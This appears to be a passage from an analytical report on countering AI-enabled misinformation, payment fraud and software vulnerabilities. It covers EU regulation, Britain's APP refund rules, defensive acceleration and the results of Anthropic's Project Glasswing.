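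The European Union has taken the opposite course. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections. The European Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The EU also has a voluntary code on disinformation, which X left in 2023. The code includes a rapid-response system for elections that lets fact-checkers and civil society groups send urgent warnings to participating platforms.

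X is still subject to the law, but enforcement is slow. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission fined it €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. A fine imposed years after an election can encourage a platform to prepare for the next one, but a warning has to work within hours. Researchers still depend on the platform's cooperation to make a warning work that quickly.

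### Labels on genuine pictures

Provenance labels instead mark genuine material. Under the main standard, C2PA, a camera attaches a signed record to each picture, editing software adds any edits to the record, and a platform shows it to viewers. The record is hard to forge but easy to lose before it reaches viewers. If 80 percent each of cameras, editing programs and platforms supported the standard, independently of one another, only 51 percent of pictures would reach viewers with a complete record.

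Platforms have been a weak point. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying such a record to eight of them. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, in a description they had to click to see.

Wide adoption matters because forgers can leave the label off. If 10 percent of genuine news pictures carry one and fakes never do, a missing label is almost no evidence of forgery, since 90 percent of genuine pictures lack one too. If 95 percent carry one, a fake is 20 times as likely as a genuine picture to lack it. Early adopters therefore get little benefit until most others join them, like the students who chose a high effort while others chose a low one. Even without other adopters, though, a newspaper can use a label to prove that a disputed picture is genuine.

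### Whether more fakes mean more harm

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, warn that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, join real communities and adjust their tactics to what works. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like the majority view, and people often go along with what they think others believe, so it would not need to convince anyone of a particular lie.

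In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. The internet already held far more falsehoods than anyone could read, and a small minority of people account for most of the misinformation that gets read, usually because it suits what they already think. If demand limits how much misinformation people read, extra fakes mostly compete with other fakes for the same readers.

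The records of Matryoshka mostly support the second view, since its output almost quadrupled and researchers still found little real engagement. But reach can also depend on luck. Nazari and Smirnova note that some earlier Matryoshka videos found much larger audiences after genuine influencers shared them. If each item has a 1 percent chance of this, the chance of at least one success in a month is 17 percent with 19 items and 52 percent with 73. Producing more items can therefore matter even when almost all of them fail, because the attacker needs only one to succeed.

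The known campaigns are also a biased sample, because researchers find clumsy ones most easily. A swarm that blended in would not appear in these records. Researchers could estimate how many campaigns go unseen by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 60 campaigns, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first team has found 60 percent of the second team's campaigns. If that rate holds for all campaigns, there are about 100, of which neither team found about 20. This estimate would still miss campaigns too well hidden for either team's method. To check for those, researchers could plant harmless AI personas on a platform, with its permission, and count how many the platform catches.

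Other observations could distinguish between the two views more directly. If demand is the limit, the time real people spend on falsehoods should barely change when output rises, and the readers should remain the same small minority. If swarms work as Schroeder and colleagues fear, falsehoods should start reaching people who did not look for them. Members of an infiltrated community should also misjudge what other members think, and their estimates should improve after the platform removes the personas. Most of the data needed to test this is available only to platforms, so the EU's rules on researchers' access matter.

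### The cost of correcting

Faster correction also means more mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of a million posts are false, and an automatic filter correctly judges 95 percent of the true posts and 95 percent of the false ones. It removes 9,500 false posts and 49,500 true ones, so more than four in five removals are mistakes. People can also be wrong about what is false. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when the origin of the virus had become seriously debated.

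Reversing a published correction can make people less willing to believe the next one. Many already distrust fact-checkers: Chuai and colleagues cite surveys in which half of American adults, and 70 percent of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased. Community Notes addresses this concern by requiring agreement among raters who usually disagree, and its accuracy seems to be high. In one study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, cited by Miller and colleagues, 97 percent were entirely accurate. But waiting for agreement delays publication. When Laprevotte's faster rule published notes before their status was final, about a third no longer met the rule's own standard once all the ratings were in.

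An unnecessary correction also does some harm, even if it is accurate. Purnell found that raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. A program that can write hundreds of notes a day could easily lead readers to ignore them, including the few they most need to see.

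## Field records: financial fraud

A fraudulent payment, unlike a false post, has to pass through a bank before it does harm, and the bank can refuse it. So besides a convincing story, a fraudster needs an account to receive the money and a way to move it on before anyone freezes it.

### One scam, from advert to cash

Suppose a retired teacher sees an advert for an investment fund on social media and leaves her phone number. A fraudster posing as an adviser rings and persuades her to transfer £8,000. The account belongs to a money mule, a person who lets criminals pass money through his account, often for a fee. He sends the money to a second mule, who buys cryptocurrency and sends it abroad.

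| Stage | Who could stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | Social platform | Check who is paying for the advert |
| Call | Phone network | Block numbers that scammers use |
| Decision | The victim | Look the fund up on an official register |
| Transfer | Her bank | Question her, or hold the payment |
| Arrival | The mule's bank | Freeze the account |
| Conversion | Cryptocurrency exchange | Hold the purchase |
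| Any stage | Police | Warn the victim or make arrests |

Any one of the seven can stop the scam alone, as under the best-shot rule. If each had an independent 25 percent chance of stopping it, the scam would fail 87 percent of the time. But a fraudster who tried it on 20 people would still have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The chances also aren't independent, because a victim who trusts the adviser will probably ignore her bank's warning too.

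Banks get several chances to detect some scams because the victim pays more than once. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects figures from British banks, the average romance scam involved 9.7 payments. A bank with a 10 percent chance of spotting the scam at each payment would notice 64 percent of these scams by the last payment. But scammers often start with small amounts, so the early payments look ordinary.

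Police can step in when somebody alerts them. In April 2025, staff at a British bank called them about two customers who had paid roofers £16,000 and come back for another £15,000. Officers arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van. In the United States, the FBI looks for victims of ongoing cryptocurrency scams and contacts them. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, it has warned more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million, or about $62,500 each. Such calls can be hard to believe because, according to ASIS International, fraudsters have posed as staff of the FBI's own complaint center and offered to recover victims' money.

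A scam is much harder to stop once the victim has sent the money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that British victims' banks recovered only 16 percent of the money in claims that qualified for reimbursement.

### A video call at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the company's finance chief in Britain. The sender asked for secret transfers, and the employee suspected a scam, but stopped doubting the request after a video call with people who appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. Police later said everyone else on the call was fake and the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage. The employee sent HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, and discovered the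 fraud only after checking with head office.

The employee checked the orders by looking at the people giving them, and AI defeated that check. Calling the finance chief on a known number would probably still have exposed the scam. One person might have made the video, but nobody has publicly established how many people took part. Somebody also had to supply five accounts that could each receive millions of dollars.

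Such frauds are rare in Britain and have become rarer. UK Finance counted 197 cases of "CEO fraud", in which criminals impersonate a senior manager, in 2025, down from 461 in 2021. Losses fell from £12.7 million to £5.6 million. This is some evidence against a wave of Arup-style attacks, but annual losses are a poor guide to the risk because a single loss as large as Arup's would have more than quadrupled the 2025 total.

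### Compounds and mules

Large-scale fraud has needed many people. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. Many had answered adverts for ordinary jobs and were then locked in guarded compounds. Some workers write to victims, others pose on video calls, and separate groups sell stolen data or launder the proceeds.

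AI can do much of the writing, translating and posing as someone else. It could let a small gang run conversations that once took a compound full of people, though a gang that pays its workers nothing saves less by replacing them. AI helps less with receiving the money. Suppose a gang has 100 mule accounts and each passes on £5,000 before a bank closes it. The gang can receive at most £500,000, even if it fools ten times as many victims, unless it finds more accounts. If banks closed each account after £2,500, the gang's income would halve however good its AI was.

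AI might get around this limit by helping criminals open accounts in the names of people who don't exist. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the security companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe fraudsters using deepfakes to pass identity checks when they open accounts. Both companies sell fraud detection, so they benefit from alarm about fraud, but the mechanism is plausible. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) also lists identification documents among the things scammers make with AI.

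Laundering is therefore a chokepoint, although many firms share control of it. UK Finance reports that 12,438 money mules were disrupted in 2025, based on its members' data. In May 2025 the US Treasury accused the Cambodian company Huione Group of laundering at least $4 billion, and later cut it off from American banks. The messaging service Telegram closed a marketplace linked to Huione that May, but much of the trade moved to a rival.

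Criminals can also choose among banks. Before Britain changed its rules in 2024, incoming scam money relative to all payments was 25 to 40 times as high at the worst-affected firms as at the least affected, according to Frontier Economics. Suppose nine banks in ten stop 90 percent of mule payments and the tenth stops 20 percent. A gang that spread its payments evenly would succeed 17 percent of the time, but one that knew which bank was lax and used only that bank would succeed 80 percent of the time. Raising the nine careful banks to 95 percent would not lower that second gang's success rate.

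### How much of the loss is due to AI

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before. PPC Land reports that the FBI attributed $893 million of this, about 4 percent, to schemes that referred to AI. Most of that was investment fraud, where AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

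The FBI thinks its AI figure may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls it a floor. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, so they probably miss many cases. But some may wrongly blame AI, and others may mention it only because the scammer was selling a fake AI investment. The figure also can't show how many of these victims would have lost their money to a scammer without AI.

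British banks publish no separate figure for fraud that uses AI. According to UK Finance, payment fraud of all kinds cost £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4 percent. Losses to *authorized push payment* (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money, rose 19 percent to £576 million. Losses to fraud without the account holder's permission, such as the use of stolen card details, fell 5 percent to £703 million. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* presents the two-thirds of APP cases that start online as a sign of AI use. This is weak evidence, because the share was higher in 2022, at 78 percent, before most of today's AI tools existed.

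Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which combines reports from several agencies and banks, put scam losses at A$2.03 billion in 2024, 26 percent less than in 2023. Scammers could use AI in Australia too, so the spread of AI does not make rising losses inevitable.

In Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), firms that handle payments through British apps and websites mostly describe familiar fraud methods, though their comments suggest that fraud is growing more sophisticated. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the experiments in which AI-written messages only matched human-written ones.

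### Splitting the bill in Britain

Until October 2024, a British bank that received stolen money rarely had to compensate the victim. Many large banks had joined a voluntary code for refunding their own customers. In 2023, members refunded 68 percent of their customers' APP losses, while most other firms refunded far less.

Since October 7, 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund eligible losses of up to £85,000, normally within five business days, and the bank that received the money has had to pay half of the refund. Unless the customer was vulnerable, the victim's bank can deduct up to £100 or refuse to refund a customer who was not careful enough. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities. They exclude payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

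The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made most of these rules, commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate them. Frontier compared the first year under the rules with April to December 2023, before firms had begun to prepare for them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

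After adjusting for the season, it estimated that the value of scams had fallen by 21 percent, or £73 million a year. The comparison includes only scams that victims reported within six months, so it largely misses slow investment frauds.

The banks' figures show APP losses rising in 2025, which seems to contradict this. But banks date a scam by when they close the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by the day of the payment. Victims of investment scams may take an average of 18 months to report them, which means many cases closed in 2025 began before the new rules.

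That explanation works less well for 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses in the first half of the year were 22 percent higher than a year earlier, and cases were up 25 percent. About 69 percent of the cases were purchase scams, in which victims pay for goods that never arrive and usually notice fairly soon. Yet claims that qualify for a refund have been steady. The PSR (2026) counted about 58,400 in the first quarter, 6 percent fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the growth may therefore be in cases the refund rules don't cover, but it is too early to say that the fall in the first year has lasted.

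### Did the rule cause the fall?

Every British firm came under the rules at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that the rules mattered is that the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23 percent, and some did not improve at all.

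Some of this difference could be luck, because firms that had an unusually bad 2023 would tend to improve anyway. But the gap before the rules was so wide that luck is unlikely to explain most of it. In interviews with Frontier Economics, one firm that had not joined the voluntary code called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls, including better monitoring of incoming money. Firms that already refunded their customers mostly said the rule had sped up existing plans.

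Charging the receiving bank also means a regulator does not need to know in advance which bank is the weakest link, because the bank that receives the most stolen money pays the most. A donor in Varian's weakest-link model would want the same targeting.

Other things changed at about the same time. More firms began to offer Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name a customer types matches the name on the account. The largest banks had used it since 2020, so its expansion probably explains only part of the fall. A law that took effect at the end of October 2024 let banks hold suspicious payments for up to four business days. From March 2025, social platforms had a legal duty to tackle illegal content, including fraud.

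The PSR sees no sign that the promise of reimbursement has made people less careful. This is not strong evidence, because only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the policy existed. Banks rejected about 3 percent of claims for lack of care, though some banks told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to apply.

### Where the fraud may have gone

Losses on payments abroad from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the new rules caused all of this £39 million increase, the fraud they pushed abroad was worth more than half of what they prevented at home. Which? (2026), a British consumer group, also points to a sharp rise in scam transfers between customers of the same bank, which the rules do not cover. In the UK Finance data, these transfers more than tripled in 2025 to nearly 18,000, but they were worth only £9.2 million.

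The timing suggests the rules caused only part of the increase abroad. These losses, including those from business accounts, rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024 and £69.6 million in 2025. More than half of the rise came in 2024, when the rules were in force for less than three months. But firms were tightening their controls before the deadline, which could have pushed some fraud abroad early.

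A larger shift had begun well before the rules. UK Finance counts two kinds of scam separately. In one, the fraudster diverts a payment meant for someone else, for example by sending a fake invoice in a builder's name. In the other, the victim pays the intended recipient, who turns out to be a fraudster.

| APP losses | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment diverted | £284 million | £139 million |
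| Recipient a fraud | £299 million | £437 million |
| Total | £583 million | £576 million |

One kind of fraud halved and the other grew by almost the same amount. Name checks and warnings work best against diverted payments, where the account name is often wrong. They don't help a victim who wants to pay a fraudulent fund and has typed its name correctly. The totals don't show whether the same criminals switched from one kind to the other or different criminals took advantage of the growth of online selling and investing.

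Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year more on prevention and administration because of the rules. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracted the whole £39 million increase abroad, which gave a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. It still thinks the true benefit is probably positive, because fraud might have grown without the rules.

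### Making platforms and phone companies pay

Banks complain that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. In 2025, 66 percent of British authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases started online and 17 percent through phone networks, though these shares depend on victims' memories. UK Finance represents banks, which would save money if others shared the losses, but its argument about incentives is sound. If a platform could spend £10 to stop an advert that would lead to scams costing banks £1,000, it would save £10 by doing nothing, and might also earn money from the advert.

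Singapore and Australia have extended responsibility beyond banks, in different ways.

| | Scams covered | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Domestic transfers that the victim authorized | Sending and receiving firms, half each |
| Singapore | Phishing that leads to payments the victim did not authorize | The bank if it failed in a duty, then the phone company if it did, otherwise the victim |
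| Australia | Scams that reach consumers through designated industries | Any bank, phone company or platform that broke its duties |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024. Banks must, for example, impose a 12-hour cooling-off period on risky actions after a customer sets up a new security token, and phone companies must filter text messages that contain known malicious links. A firm that has done everything on its list owes nothing, so it gains little from inventing a better defense. A British bank can owe a refund even after taking every reasonable precaution, so it has a reason to keep improving. Singapore's framework also leaves out investment and romance scams, and does not make social platforms share the losses.

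Scam losses in Singapore fell by about 13 percent in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million. The framework can account for little of the fall, since it covers only one kind of scam. The government had also relaunched an app for checking suspicious calls and messages, and banks had begun to replace one-time passcodes, which fraudsters can trick people into revealing. Since July 2025 the police have also been able to restrict a person's bank account when they believe the person is about to pay a scammer and will not listen to them.

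Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, has the widest reach. It requires firms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. But its duties apply to an industry only after the government designates that industry, and victims get no automatic refund. Australian losses fell in 2024, before the law passed. By then the government had opened the Anti-Scam Centre, banks had agreed on a joint set of safeguards, and regulators were taking down fake investment sites. Losses fell by about as much as in Britain without a compulsory refund, so the British refund rule may not explain all of Britain's decline. But the two countries count losses differently, and reported losses can also fall because fewer victims come forward.

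### Pooling what banks know

A bank may miss a money mule because it sees only its own customers. Suppose five people at five banks each send £900 to the same account, which forwards everything within an hour. Each sending bank sees one ordinary payment. Anyone who could see all five payments and the transfer that followed would have much better grounds for suspicion.

In 2023 the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, reported on Project Aurora, a test of this idea against money laundering. Researchers generated artificial payment data, planted laundering schemes in it, and compared what monitors could detect within one bank, within a country and across borders. They also tried encryption methods that let banks analyze data together without showing one another their customers' records. Programs that searched the pooled payment network for patterns found up to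 three times as many complex schemes as ordinary rules applied at each bank separately, with up to 80 percent fewer false alarms.

That comparison changes both the data and the method, so the gain can't all be credited to pooling. Hertha, a later project with the Bank of England, also used artificial data but gives a better idea of what pooling adds to banks' own work. Analysis of the whole payment system helped banks find 12 percent more criminal accounts, and 26 percent more when the schemes were unfamiliar.

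Artificial data lets researchers know exactly which accounts are criminal, whereas real records contain undiscovered crimes. But the planted criminals behave as the designers imagined, while real ones could respond to pooled monitoring by using more accounts, smaller sums or a country that does not take part.

There is less evidence from actual intelligence sharing. UK Finance worked with a major platform to test whether shared intelligence could improve advert screening, and detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30 percent. Its members also exchanged more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, saving an estimated £4.9 million, or about £5 per record.

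Banks told Frontier Economics that sharing data is worth little until most firms join and that it costs small firms relatively more. Smaller firms' data may matter most. Plenitude Consulting reports that, in the regulator's figures, the rate of incoming fraud at firms outside the 14 largest banking groups was 41 times the rate at those groups.

Privacy law is another obstacle. In Britain and the European Union, a bank needs a legal basis to share personal data and may share only what the purpose requires. Preventing fraud can be such a basis, but sending every customer's payment records to a common database is harder to justify than sending details of a suspect. A 2023 British law protects banks from claims of breach of confidence when they share information about economic crime, but they must still obey data-protection law. Five Dutch banks set up a company in 2020 to monitor their business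 customers' payments jointly. They scaled it back after new EU rules limited such sharing largely to higher-risk customers.

Competition law applies because banks are rivals. They may warn one another about a suspicious account, but they may not share pricing plans or agree to turn away a group of customers. A shared blacklist can come close to such an agreement, and one bank's mistake could leave an innocent person unable to open an account anywhere. Banks can reduce this risk by treating a warning as a reason to investigate and by giving customers a quick way to correct errors.

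### Holding up honest payments

Stopping more scams usually means delaying more honest payments. In Britain, scams account for £116 of every £1 million sent. At that rate, a filter that stopped 90 percent of scam money and 1 percent of honest money would stop about £96 of honest money for every £1 of scam money. A customer may not mind answering a question, but a delay of several days could cause a family to lose the house they are trying to buy.

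Frontier Economics found that checks had increased, mainly on riskier payments such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and that the use of fast transfers was still growing each year. It did not estimate the cost of the inconvenience in money. Before the rules took effect, the regulator had forecast that delays and extra checks would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that forecast from the evaluation's most cautious estimate would give a range from a £29 million loss to a £2 million gain.

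## Programs to speed up defense, and what they have achieved

Britain's refund rule made banks pay for fraud so that they would do more to stop it. Defensive acceleration, the strategy of getting protective technology ready first, focuses more on tools than on incentives.

### What to build first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Timing matters even if every technology eventually arrives. If a tool for making a new kind of pathogen were due in five years and a defense against it in eight, the world would be exposed for three years. Bringing the defense forward by two years and delaying the tool by one would close the gap.

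*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies early. For example, if a laboratory studies a dangerous virus, better containment would make an escape less likely (safety), a vaccine would limit the damage if the virus escaped (defense), and a harmless relative of the virus might answer the same scientific question (substitution).

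In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, Buterin called for faster work on physical, biological, computer and information defense. The sequel, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), explains that the "d" also stands for decentralized and democratic. Buterin wants defenses that don't depend on the assumption that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". An air filter meets this condition because it is of little use to someone spreading a disease. A program that finds flaws in software meets it less clearly, because attackers can use it too.

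Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fizzles out because most buildings already filter their air and about 60 percent of people follow simple advice, such as wearing a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus. This could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, filters halve that number, and following the advice cuts a person's transmission by two thirds. Each case then leads to 0.9 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. Without the filters, each case would lead to 1.8. Many building owners have to install filters, but they can do so years before an outbreak.

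The 2023 essay inspired the startup incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a program for companies that build defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization whose podcast interviewed Buterin.

### Why not restrict the dangerous tools instead

Buterin thinks that broad restrictions on technology would be harmful and unstable, since whoever cheats gets ahead. Rules also go out of date. SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterward, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments would also probably exempt their own armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

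Strict control also requires someone to exercise it. Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a hypothetical society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads sound and video for computers to check. Buterin objects that the central authority is often itself the source of the risk. He cites COVID-19, which he thinks may have come from government-funded research.

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that superintelligent AI may be only a few years away, which is too soon for society to wait for better vaccines and safer software. Past successes such as the repair of the ozone layer are also less reassuring than they look. Governments acted after scientists had measured the damage, but a defense that comes after the first attack is useless if nobody survives it.

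He therefore accepts two kinds of restriction as stopgaps. One is legal liability for harm, which could fall on the users and developers of AI and even on the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. A school would then have a strong reason to patch a neglected server that an attacker could use. But liability would not provide a technician to do the work, so it could bankrupt the weakest defenders without making them safer.

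The other measure is a pause button, for use only if liability seems too weak. Large AI computers would contain a chip that lets them run only with fresh signatures each week from three international bodies. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's computing power for AI by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Because all three bodies must sign, a government could not quietly exempt its army, but the refusal or failure of any one body would also stop the computers for everyone who depends on them. Buterin regards both measures as temporary, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now.

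### Who gains from AI in computer security

Speeding up defense is easier to justify if AI favors defenders anyway. Lohn concluded from his list of arguments that there is no single answer to whether it does across all of cyber conflict. The list includes the attacker's need for only one success, the defenders' greater numbers and the defenders' control of the terrain, which is the network itself. A network's owner can remove features that nobody uses, plant decoys and limit which machines may connect to each other, so that an intruder who breaks into an isolated print server, for example, gains very little.

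AI could make such redesign much cheaper. But small schools usually run software as the vendor delivered it, so an attacker who has studied one such school also knows how thousands of others are set up.

Slayton (2017) argued in the journal *International Security* that the balance between cyber offense and defense depends mainly on how well organizations manage their technology. She found that Stuxnet, the attack that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. A later article in the same journal predicts that AI will favor cyber defense. If Slayton is right about management, the first to benefit will be organizations that already manage their technology well, which need the advantage least.

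Both sides expect AI to find more flaws, so counting newly found ones cannot settle the dispute. Optimists should expect serious flaws to become scarce in programs that AI has searched for a long time, and working exploits to become more expensive. They are wrong if AI keeps finding as many serious flaws each month in a program whose code hardly changes. Pessimists should expect more break-ins even at organizations that install patches promptly. If break-ins there fall while attackers have AI as good as the defenders', pessimists are wrong about well-run organizations, though they could still be right about the rest.

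### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers.

The model first identifies a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who write and publish a patch. Some maintainers ask Anthropic to skip the review and send them everything the model finds.

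Anthropic counts these steps on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list. Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, recorded the September totals in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The newest totals are from Anthropic (2026).

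| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

From May to November, Anthropic's models produced about 91 candidate flaws a day. Anthropic reported about 21 a day, and maintainers patched about 3. As far as Anthropic could tell, the number of flaws that maintainers knew about but had not patched rose from about 1,500 to 4,458. Faghani's equations predict this kind of backlog when a company finds flaws faster than it can fix them.

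Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, or 17 percent. But faster review alone would mostly shift the backlog to the maintainers. Some had already asked for fewer reports because they needed time to write patches, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

That update also puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. This figure is too optimistic as a forecast because it leaves out flaws that are still unpatched. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

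### How bad the numbers are

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure". It compares the 217 flaws marked fixed with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6 percent. It is fairer to compare fixes with the 5,087 reports, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported. Anthropic counted 629 patches, or 12 percent of the reports.

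KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traces much of the disagreement to the two counts of fixes. The ledger lists individual findings and names the affected project only after the confidentiality period ends, so its count of fixes probably lags behind the dashboard's. VulnCheck emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the dashboard gained 208 patches over the same two months. That is still poor progress, since Anthropic sent nearly 2,800 more reports in that time.

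VulnCheck also misreads the 1,654 findings that the ledger marks as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. Anthropic had been counting some flaws more than once, and when it corrected this on November 2, its totals for reported and acknowledged findings fell.

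There is better evidence that other people are finding the same flaws. In September Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. In another case, the security company AISLE had supplied a fix for a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms judged 94.2 percent of the candidates they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. The figure also leaves out the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review, which make up more than half of its reports.

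The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data in a huge number of devices, had a much worse experience. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. About three quarters of the reports with a verdict were therefore wrong, and each wrong report took up a maintainer's time. This is only one project, and curl may be an unusually hard place to find flaws because experts have searched it for years.

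Claude also overstates how serious flaws are. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Selection explains some of this gap, because Anthropic reports the findings that look most serious first, and findings picked for their high ratings will tend to get lower ratings from a second reviewer.

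Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated, but the low number could also mean that defenders patched the dangerous flaws in time or that attackers had plenty of easier ones to use.

Some doubts are harder to resolve because Anthropic keeps so much private. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticized the lack of detail. Anthropic has since published more, but outsiders still can't examine flaws whose details it is withholding.

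### Repairs outside the ledger

The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits the partners' fixes to their own products. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

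Organizations fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Anthropic's paying customers used a different tool, Claude Security, to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws from Anthropic's scans. Anthropic similarly explains that companies repair their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who have to work through a formal reporting process.

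Checking findings more thoroughly before reporting them may also help raise repair rates. KIberblick runs a small AI scanner that verifies each finding before sending it to maintainers with proof. KIberblick reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. These projects may have been easier to fix than those in Glasswing, but the result suggests that low repair rates are not inevitable.

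The number of patches doesn't measure how many users are protected, because that also depends on how each patch reaches them. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla can protect most of its users within days. Glasswing also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would let an attacker create a convincing fake bank website. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but many device makers must now include the fix in their own updates.

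Nobody has yet shown that Glasswing reduced the number of successful attacks. When Anthropic (2026) launched its wider Cyber Mission in October, it said Glasswing had not "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A randomized trial could measure the effect better than a tally of patches. If more projects ask for scans than Anthropic can handle, it could choose by lottery which go first, then count how many flaws attackers exploit in each group.

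### A contest, and programs from OpenAI

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, shows how quickly AI systems can repair software without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, or 80 percent of those they found. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. Patches took an average of 45 minutes, and a task cost about $152.

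The contest suggests that writing the patch is often no longer the slowest step in fixing a flaw. It does not show that AI could have fixed 80 percent of Glasswing's flaws, because the organizers knew where the planted flaws were and could test the patches automatically, while a maintainer has to decide whether an unfamiliar patch is safe for millions of users. The teams released their systems as open source, so defenders and attackers anywhere can use them.

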